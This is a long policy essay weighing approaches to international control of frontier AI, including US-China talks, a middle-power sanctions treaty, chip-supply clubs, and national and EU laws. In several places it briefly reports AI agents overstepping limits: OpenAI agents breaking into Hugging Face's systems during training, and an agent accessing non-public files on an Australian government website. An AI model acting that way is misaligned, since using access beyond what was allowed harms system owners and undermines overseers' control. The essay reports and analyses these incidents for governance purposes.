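Finke connects the gap to the conditions for relaxing the limits. Ideally those conditions would track the real danger, for example by requiring progress in research on controlling AI. But such progress is harder to verify than the passing of a fixed date. Finke thinks a leader with a large advantage could accept conditions that tracked the danger more closely, even if they were harder to check, but only if its main concern was reducing risk. A leader that cared mostly about staying ahead might prefer vague conditions because they would be easier to dispute.

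How far the parties are ahead of countries outside the treaty also matters. Finke imagines that NATO's members and China sign, while some much less capable states stay out. One of these states then acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke would let a party leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which would be early enough to stay ahead of the newcomer. The MIRI draft would require 12 months' notice. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to leave.

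The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, and one reason President George W. Bush gave was that it needed protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The United States and China might likewise abandon limits on AI that both had kept if a third country were catching up. A deal that began with two parties would probably need others to join to last for decades.

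### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Under MIRI's plan, the two governments would move toward its draft in stages. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips and research at home. Next, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and invite other countries to join only after these steps.

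In September 2026 the United States and China took a step that resembles part of the second stage. After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

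On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He said they had agreed to establish the incident channel, which implies that it was not yet working. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

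Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.

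Bessent gave the most specific promise in a television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in every military decision made by AI and not to let it act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written declaration in Shenzhen, but its four points deal with UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and none mentions AI, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

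Even a written promise about military decisions would do little about a company that trains a system it cannot control. As of late November 2026, neither government appears to have agreed to announce its training runs to the other or to limit them, and the incident channel does not appear to have opened.

The two countries kept competing even as they held talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump said afterwards that the two countries could develop safeguards together, but signalled he would keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

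These events give the two-power approach some support. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, but he was willing to discuss safeguards with Xi. For now, direct talks may be the only AI negotiations that his administration takes seriously. So far, those talks have produced promises to communicate, which are much easier to make than a promise to let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre.

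Trump and Xi may meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of large economies, due near Miami on 14 and 15 December. In July, unnamed sources described the summit as a backdrop for such a meeting, according to Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026). The summit's main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026). The United States has not invited South Africa, a G20 member that signed the Call for Control.

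### Can two governments make rules for everyone?

India shows why other governments might resist. Suppose India joined the MIRI agreement, and an Indian laboratory wanted to use 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train a model for Indian languages. The laboratory would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and either could refuse. India has fought a war with China and still disputes their border, so its government would be giving a rival a veto over Indian research. American laboratories would also need Chinese approval, but the United States would get a veto over Chinese laboratories in return, while India would get no veto over anyone. India has long rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, because it recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars all other parties from having nuclear weapons.

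Consensus in the Council would also prevent other countries from overruling the two powers. If a challenge inspection needed the consent of both, either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still watch the other with its own intelligence services, and their rivalry would give each a reason to expose cheating. But that safeguard would fail if both wanted to loosen the rules, because they could agree to raise the limits or grant themselves exceptions, and the other parties could not outvote them.

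Fairness aside, the two powers might be unable to enforce their rules alone. They would depend on other governments to find hidden chips, question researchers and stop smugglers, and a government that had joined under threat of sanctions might do these jobs badly. A quarrel between the two powers, over Taiwan for example, could also stall the agreement. The existing limits would remain in force, but the Council could not tighten them as training methods improved, and any emergency change would expire after 30 days.

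Supporters of a two-power deal can reply that a wider agreement reached without the United States and China would bind neither of them. All 193 UN members had a place at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, but having a place gave none of them power over American or Chinese laboratories. A treaty among the other 191 would be fairer to India, but Indians would still face most of the same danger. The United States and China can also limit their own developers without anyone's permission, and other countries would benefit if they did.

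This reply is convincing about who should move first, but it does not show that the same two governments should have the only votes once other countries have joined. The case for other countries' consent becomes much stronger when the two start to inspect, sanction or threaten them. The United States and China could begin by limiting themselves and give later members votes on the rules that apply to everyone. Each new veto would slow decisions, while under majority voting Washington or Beijing could be outvoted on what it considers its own security. Scher and colleagues leave the Council's membership to negotiation. Countries that the two powers need would have the most influence in that negotiation before they signed.

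## The case for a coalition that starts without them

Countries that the United States and China need could write a safety treaty among themselves before either power agrees to anything, apply it to their own developers, and then use trade to push both powers to join. Supporters of this plan look mainly to middle powers, meaning other states that have enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect AI policy.

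The first argument for starting without the United States and China is that people in other countries share the danger but have no vote on how much risk the leading developers take. These people make up almost four fifths of the world's population.

The two leaders also show little sign of holding back on their own. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the next day that rapid progress was no reason to stop development or restrict it through new global institutions, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report. Trump and Xi have since talked about safeguards, but neither has agreed to limit training.

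Finally, other countries can apply pressure. They produce more than half of the world's output and buy a lot of American and Chinese technology. If enough of them acted together, they could make it expensive to stay outside their treaty. If all three points are right, these countries have a reason not to wait for a deal between the United States and China, because waiting lets the two governments that would give up the most decide whether anyone starts.

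### How a middle-power agreement would work

The most detailed plan of this kind is a proposed treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. It would take its limits and inspections from elsewhere, for example from the MIRI draft. The proposal focuses on how a group without either superpower could pressure the rest of the world into accepting such limits.

The drafters think that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence and that none of them can stop it alone. Without a coalition, these countries may end up supporting one superpower in the hope that it avoids a catastrophe and respects their independence after it wins. The drafters call this the "Vassal's Wager".

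Their alternative has five main parts:

1. Governments sign, but the agreement takes effect only when its signatories have at least 20 per cent of world GDP and at least 20 per cent of world population. Until then, a government can show that it is willing to act without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions that are too weak to work.
2. Once the agreement is in force, members control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict the AI services they import from them. The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents.
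3. The agreement defines in advance which kinds of AI research count as breaches, and sets a penalty for each. If an outsider's research becomes more dangerous, the penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
4. All members impose each penalty at the same time. An outsider can predict what will follow a breach, and it has to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.
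5. In extreme cases, members may claim a right of self-defence, on the ground that some AI research threatens them as much as an armed attack would.

The fourth part addresses the weakness Barrett saw in large treaties, which is that a defector may doubt that many countries would punish it. A list of agreed penalties makes the threat clearer, but each government would still have to impose its share of the penalties, perhaps under a leader who had not signed the agreement.

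The fifth part is much harder to believe. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model comes close to one. The two most likely targets, the United States and China, also have nuclear weapons, so a group of middle powers could hardly expect either to give way to a threat to bomb its data centres.

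### The fear of being the last one out

The drafters expect a coalition with 20 per cent of the world economy to attract more members, because each new member makes its market larger and leaves outsiders with fewer trading partners. They do not expect it to defeat a superpower at that size. Eventually one superpower might join, and the other would then be outside a coalition that included most of the world.

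Some rough arithmetic shows how quickly its position would change. Let *c* be the coalition's share of world GDP, *s* the share of the superpower that is still deciding, and *r* the share of its rival. The coalition then makes up this part of the economy outside the undecided superpower:

- *c* ÷ (1 − *s*) while the rival stays out
- (*c* + *r*) ÷ (1 − *s*) once the rival has joined

In 2024 the United States had about 26 per cent of world GDP and China about 17 per cent. If China stayed outside a coalition with 20 per cent of world GDP, it would risk its trade with about 24 per cent of the economy beyond its borders. That share would rise to about 55 per cent if the United States joined the coalition. For the United States, the share would rise from about 27 to 50 per cent if China joined.

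The drafters hope that each superpower will see this danger and join before its rival can isolate it. That may work for the second superpower to join but not for the first, which would have to stop its own research while its rival carried on, and rely on the coalition to stop the rival. While both stayed out, the sanctions would hurt both, and a government that cared mainly about staying ahead might accept losses that its rival shared.

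The coalition would also need to form quickly. The drafters think diplomacy and economic pressure might be enough if it formed early. They think the later stages of the race would be worse than nuclear deterrence, in which each side can destroy the other and neither gains by striking first. A country that had automated AI research might keep pulling ahead until nobody could challenge it. Once a superpower thought it was close to that point, it might accept even complete isolation for a while. The Council of Europe's convention is not an encouraging example, since after two years it still lacks the five ratifications it needs.

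### The Call for Control

The closest thing to such a coalition so far is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. Støre said they were responding to concerns that people from AI companies had raised about increasingly capable systems, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). When Støre asked Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, to join, Carney accepted within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr.

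The statement makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and widen access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating the kind of institution that Guterres also urged, which could convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

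News reports put the number of countries that signed at 20, 21 or 22. The original list, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names, but two are Finland's president and prime minister, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

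The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Some may still be open to the idea. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency. At the General Assembly, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, pressed for stronger controls.

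The Call is not binding. It creates no agency or testing regime and does not specify which capabilities would trigger action, as *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out. Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said the Call "has no real power" (Eriksen, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, 2026).

Leaders from 31 countries later joined an online meeting about the Call. Experts from interested states will now study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. The meeting suggests interest has grown, although a leader can attend without endorsing the text.

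Signing the Call required very little of these governments. They did not promise to restrict trade with the United States or China, and they asked all UN members to explore an institution, a process that the two powers could obstruct. The list shows which governments might begin talks on a coalition, but it is much weaker evidence of which would accept the cost of sanctions.

### Would the signatories be large enough?

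The Call's 20 countries can illustrate the middle-power agreement's numerical test. The figures below are rounded shares based on World Bank data for 2024, when world GDP was about $111 trillion at market exchange rates and world population was about 8.1 billion.

| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Call's 20 countries | 15% | 6% | No |
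| The 20 and the rest of the European Union | 24% | 9% | No |
| The 20 and India | 19% | 24% | No, just short on GDP |
| The 20, India and Britain | 22% | 25% | Yes |
| The 20, India and the rest of the European Union | 28% | 27% | Yes |

The 20 countries fail both tests, with about $17 trillion of GDP and about 490 million people. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, but that does not commit France, Italy, Poland or the other EU members whose leaders were absent. If all those members joined, the group would pass the GDP test but still have less than half the people it needed.

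Adding India would change the population result, because nearly 18 per cent of the world's people live there. It would add only about 3.5 percentage points of GDP, so the group would probably need one more large economy. Any one of Britain, France or Japan would be enough.

The GDP result with India is close enough that a change in exchange rates could reverse it. The choice of GDP measure matters even more. Economists often adjust GDP for local prices, since a dollar buys more in Delhi than in Oslo. That adjustment more than doubles India's share, so India and the 20 might then pass without anyone else. The treaty would have to specify the measure, or governments could disagree about whether it was in force.

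Without India, the 20 would need roughly a billion more people from other countries to reach the population threshold. Adding Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh would barely be enough. India could therefore demand major concessions for joining, and so could any large economy whose membership would bring the group to the required GDP total.

A coalition could pass the test and still have little power over AI. It could have a fifth of the world's people and output but make no advanced chips or the machines that produce them. The Netherlands, which makes some of those machines, probably matters more to an export ban than its 1 per cent share of world GDP suggests.

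### Selling AI only if it passes safety tests

A country can set conditions for selling in its own market without waiting for a treaty. Its parliament could ban companies from selling an AI model there until independent experts have tested it. If several countries accepted the same tests, a company could pass once and sell in all of them, but it would lose all those customers if it refused to be tested.

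The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, wants every country to do something like this. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked governments to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also called for licences before a system is developed and again before it is released, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself.

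The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, made a narrower demand at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026. She wants her government to buy an AI system only if it gets the right to switch the system off, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. She also thinks an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados.

A large AI company could refuse a demand from Barbados and hardly notice the lost sales. It would find a group with 15 per cent of world GDP harder to ignore. How much the group could demand would depend on what it cost the company to comply. If a company had $100 billion in annual sales, and made $15 billion of them in the group's countries at a profit of $5 billion, it would have good reason to accept tests that cost $200 million a year. But it would probably refuse to abandon a research programme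 that it expected to earn hundreds of billions.

The company's attitude may matter as well as its costs. According to Digi24's *SUA resping „controlului global” al inteligenței artificiale*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, another leading American developer, asked the UN Security Council in September for closer international cooperation, and Amodei favoured common global standards for testing models. Companies that already want common standards might accept a shared test even if the White House disliked it.

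But conditions on sales mostly affect finished products. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during training and testing, before any customer could have bought that version. To prevent this, foreign governments would have to make sales depend on how a company ran its laboratory, as Aguirre's pre-development licences would. They would then need inspectors in California, or reports from someone they trusted there. Open-weight models are a different problem, because people can run them without a sale that a regulator could block.

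Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, doubts that governments should put their effort into a new agreement. He says the negotiations would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he thinks the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking, and by holding developers liable. He expects the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions to end irresponsible conduct soon.

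Spielkamp's proposal would be quicker than a treaty, but it depends partly on the American government, which a middle-power coalition is meant to do without. European governments could act on the half that concerns European law while they negotiated with others. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked states to develop a common framework within a year. He said he wanted compatible national rules, not a single model for every country, and such rules could develop from shared conditions on sales. The summit's closing declaration was a political appeal, and there was no sign that the American or Chinese government supported it.

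### Could the two powers absorb the pressure, or punish it?

Critics of the coalition plan doubt that economic pressure would change what the United States or China does. Digi24 reports that Christopher Painter, a cybersecurity coordinator at the US State Department under Obama and Trump, told Politico that other countries' efforts would have limited effect without the United States because so many of the laboratories are there. The countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI that others have developed. Being customers gives them some leverage, but they would also be the first to suffer if they banned the best services. A Spanish company that lost access to American models would have to compete with American companies that still used them.

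A simple calculation shows why sanctions might fail. Let *p* be the chance that a government thinks it has of winning the race, *V* what it expects to gain by winning, and *C* the cost of isolation. If it only weighs average gains against average costs, it will stay out of the agreement as long as

*p* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose isolation would cut a country's national income by a tenth for five years, a total loss of half a year's income. If its government expects victory to double national income for 20 years, the gain is 20 years' income, and it would continue if it thought its chance of winning was above 2.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 20). These numbers are invented, but a government that believed the largest claims about superintelligence would be very hard to deter.

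If the government also believes that it might lose control of what it builds, with catastrophic results, *V* is lower and could be negative. Sanctions are therefore most likely to work on a government that already has doubts about the race. A coalition might never be able to apply enough economic pressure to succeed with that alone, but it might need much less if it could offer convincing evidence of danger.

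The two powers could also retaliate. Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks because of it. Carney, the prime minister who dropped the tax, later signed the Call for Control. A treaty would strengthen his position if other members shared the damage from retaliation, but Washington could still threaten each of them over something unrelated to AI, such as defence. Eleven of the Call's 20 countries belong to NATO and rely on the United States for part of their defence.

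Canada gave way when it was acting alone, so its retreat does not show whether a group of 20 or 40 countries would stay united. But it suggests that penalties would not be enough, and that coalition members would also have to compensate any country that the United States or China singled out, for instance by buying the goods it could no longer sell there. The American response would also depend on what the coalition demanded. Washington might tolerate a safety test that American companies were willing to take, but it would probably fight a rule that required them to stop training their best models.

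### Trading support for guarantees

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends that middle powers use their influence differently. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, probably in data centres in the United States and under US jurisdiction. The United States could then come to produce, for example, 99 per cent of world GDP, and other countries would have almost nothing it needed.

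Other countries have something to offer now. Forethought considers it unclear whether the United States or China will reach superintelligence first, or which would come out ahead in the rapid industrial growth that followed, so the United States needs help to beat China. Forethought advises other countries to give that help in return for guarantees about their own future. The advice is aimed particularly at liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of Europe.

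This bargain requires much less of the United States than a halt does, and offers it an advantage over China. A government that relies on American protection, such as Japan's, might also find the bargain much safer than joining a plan to sanction its ally.

The weakness of such guarantees is that they would matter most once the United States no longer needed anyone's help. If the United States then refused to give Japan a promised share of the new wealth, Japan would have no way to enforce the promise. The best guarantees would therefore be ones Japan could collect early, such as large data centres on its territory or its own copies of the most capable models. Even these might lose their value if American systems kept improving and Japan's did not.

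The bargain also does little about loss of control. Helping the United States could speed up the race, and even a country with excellent guarantees would suffer if the winning system escaped its developers' control. Forethought's advice suits governments that mainly fear being left behind, but those that mainly fear a catastrophe have more reason to form a coalition, provided they think it could slow the race in time.

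The two strategies compete for the same countries. Britain and Japan have not signed the Call, and either would add more economic weight to the coalition than most of its current signatories do. If they made separate deals to support Washington, the remaining countries would have a smaller market and less technology to withhold. But a middle power could also ask for safety measures in return for its support. Japan might offer to help the United States on condition that independent experts could test American models during training, and that Washington kept trying to negotiate the same terms with Beijing.

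## The case against relying on a universal treaty

Supporters of a two-power deal and of a middle-power coalition disagree about who should begin, but most of them hope nearly every country will eventually accept the same limits. Others think that goal is unreachable or dangerous in itself. They would instead keep the technology among a few suppliers, regulate laboratories at home, or build defences that work whether or not anyone signs a treaty.

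### Keeping the technology inside a club

Countries that supply advanced chips can restrain a country that never agreed to a treaty. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of these chips, and few states have companies that make the chips, their memory or the machines that produce them. If those states blocked sales to a country with no safeguards, its developers would struggle to train a frontier model, even if its laws allowed it. Nobody would have to persuade its government to join, reward it for joining or inspect its data centres.

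The club could also be small, because it needs full control of only one thing that every dangerous project requires. A treaty, by contrast, can fail if even one dangerous country stays out.

The nearest thing to such a club is Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, according to VOA. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* reports that the group had 26 signatories by November 2026. On 15 November, ten of them went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

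According to the full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories will together protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, power supplies and communications that AI supply chains depend on. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience.

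None of this limits what anyone may build. The ten governments did not promise to test models, cap training or refuse sales to any particular country. They reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own export rules. To turn Pax Silica into a safety club, they would still have to agree on what to withhold and from whom. Helberg has shown little interest in such an agreement. At the group's June summit, he told governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

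The ten also lacked two of the most important suppliers, Taiwan for chips and the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

A country that the club turned away might try to build its own chips and models. Helberg argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026) that this is a mistake even for countries the United States is willing to supply, because a government that rebuilds existing technology at home will stay a generation behind. His argument is economic, but it also matters for safety. If Kenya rents American AI and never builds a frontier laboratory, there is one fewer place where somebody could train a dangerous model. But Kenya would have to trust its supplier not to cut it off, and every embargo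 on another country would weaken that trust.

China objects to exclusive groupings of countries on AI. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration the next day, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity, and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings. In the Security Council in September, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, had attacked a "petty us-versus-them clique", which he said forced other countries to use its technology instead of China's, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He said that such groups hold back smaller nations and split technical standards, which endangers global security.

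China has an obvious interest in saying so, since it is the country a club would most likely exclude, but the point about splitting is still serious. A defence and technology adviser argues in The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* that a regime without Beijing would become a Western club and invite a rival Chinese bloc with its own standards. He adds that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that rules on Western developers cannot reach these models. A rival bloc is already starting to form. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has grown from 29 members to 37 since July, and now includes Russia, Brazil and Indonesia.

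China can also withhold strategic minerals from the club. The Standard cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 such minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. Some members are hedging. Within days of signing the declaration, the leaders of Australia and Singapore met Chinese leaders and kept their own AI talks with Beijing open. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation.

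Even a perfect export ban would not restrain laboratories inside the club. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, belonged to an American company. A club could replace a treaty in dealing with capable countries that refuse to join one, but something else would have to restrain the club's leading member.

### Regulating the laboratories at home

The American government says that national law should do that job. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said that Americans' elected representatives would legislate for Americans, and advised other governments to do the same for their own people. He said the United States would keep talking to other countries, but warned that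 the talks must not move towards global governance. He thought the Security Council should help countries share good practice and build expertise at home, because "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

Kratsios had given fuller reasons in New Delhi in February, in a speech whose official text is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that an obsession with risk becomes an excuse for bureaucracy and centralisation, and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He also said a focus on speculative dangers protects established companies from competitors and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The White House summed up his message as a firm rejection of global governance in *U.S. Promotes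 AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Russia's deputy ambassador similarly told the Security Council that each state should set its own controls on AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus, according to the Xinhua report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged countries to write common rules within the UN.

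People who want a strict treaty should answer the worry about tyranny. Under the MIRI draft, for example, officials would track researchers, and two governments would hold all the votes. Voters in one country would find it much harder to change a treaty that 190 governments had ratified than to elect a parliament that would repeal a bad national law.

A more practical argument for national law is that a treaty would have to work through it anyway. If a treaty banned training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, American officials would use an American statute to close a laboratory in California that broke the ban. Congress could pass that statute without a treaty. The treaty would add assurance that other countries were enforcing the same ban.

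#### What European and American laws require

The European Union's AI Act shows that one jurisdiction can regulate developers outside its borders. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

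An American developer that sells in Germany therefore has duties under European law even if the United States imposes none. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as systems used only for military or national security purposes. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in California would have very few duties under the Act. A company could also choose not to sell in Europe. Keegan McBride and Adam Thierer, two critics of AI treaties, observed in January 2025 that many companies had already withheld models from European customers.

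American states can more easily regulate what developers do inside their laboratories. California, home to several of the leading developers, has had a law on frontier models since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

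Neither state limits how capable a model may be, and the fines are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes. The largest European fine would equal about 11 days of its revenue. The state laws may also not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

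#### The White House accord

At the federal level, the main new instrument is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company undertook to:

- monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
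- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess it;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

As written, these promises go further than European law in one respect, because they cover training as well as finished products. The clause on hacking closely matches that summer's incidents.

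The accord is weaker because nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". It contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company could hire a friendly auditor, give the board committee a reassuring report and still keep every promise in the text. If it skipped the audit, no regulator could enforce the accord against it.

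The companies may still do what they promised. They agreed to meet regularly and set common standards, and the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). If Congress codified them and added penalties and qualified auditors, the United States would have a serious domestic safety law without any treaty.

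#### What national law leaves out

Australians cannot vote in elections for Congress or in California. Their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australia can pass its own laws under Kratsios's approach, but those laws cannot make American legislators care as much about an Australian network as about an American one.

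Americans are exposed in the same way. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* asks how fiercely guarded sovereignty would protect the United States from a pandemic that began with a weapon made abroad with AI's help. American law could stop American models from helping, but not foreign ones, and a foreign government that followed Kratsios's advice would be free not to regulate its developers.

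Not all of his critics want a single world regulator. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argued that AI changes too quickly and unpredictably for one central body to govern. They thought domestic governance alone was not enough, but preferred many overlapping forums, so that if one failed, others could carry on. Their example was the internet, which works without a central governing body. They also admitted that the internet's loose structure spread harmful information and left security flaws that engineers had to repair later. That is a worrying precedent for a technology where one failure might be irreversible.

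The adviser writing in the Indian Express suggests a division of labour. National laws would bind the laboratories, countries would agree on which capabilities trigger testing and on reporting incidents across borders, and only the most capable systems would face international inspection. This keeps most of the appeal of national law, but it would still require a small treaty, which he thinks cannot succeed without China.

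### Building defences instead

A treaty could fail even if every government signed it. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025), an essay in Lawfare, argues that states "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments" when their security or prosperity is at stake. States that comply then give up their own progress while a rival uses the time to overtake them.

They also think cheating on an AI treaty would be hard to catch. Nuclear weapons need rare, expensive or bulky parts that inspectors can look for. To judge whether an AI system is safe, inspectors would need deep access to models, data and private code, and no government or company in a close race would want a rival to have that access. Countries also don't agree on what a safe or "aligned" system is.

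A simple calculation shows how demanding inspection would have to be. Let *G* be what a government expects to gain from a secret project that nobody discovers, *P* what it would lose if caught, and *d* the chance of being caught. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *P*, which means when *d* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *P*).

To deter a government, inspectors must catch more than 75 per cent of cheats if the gain from cheating is three times the penalty, and more than 90 per cent if it is nine times the penalty.

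Another objection is that global agreements can be slow to negotiate. A group of UN experts on cybersecurity first met in 2004 and did not produce its 11 norms of responsible behaviour until 2015. AI could change radically several times in that period. The norms are also voluntary, and the permanent UN body that now continues the work still cannot bind any country.

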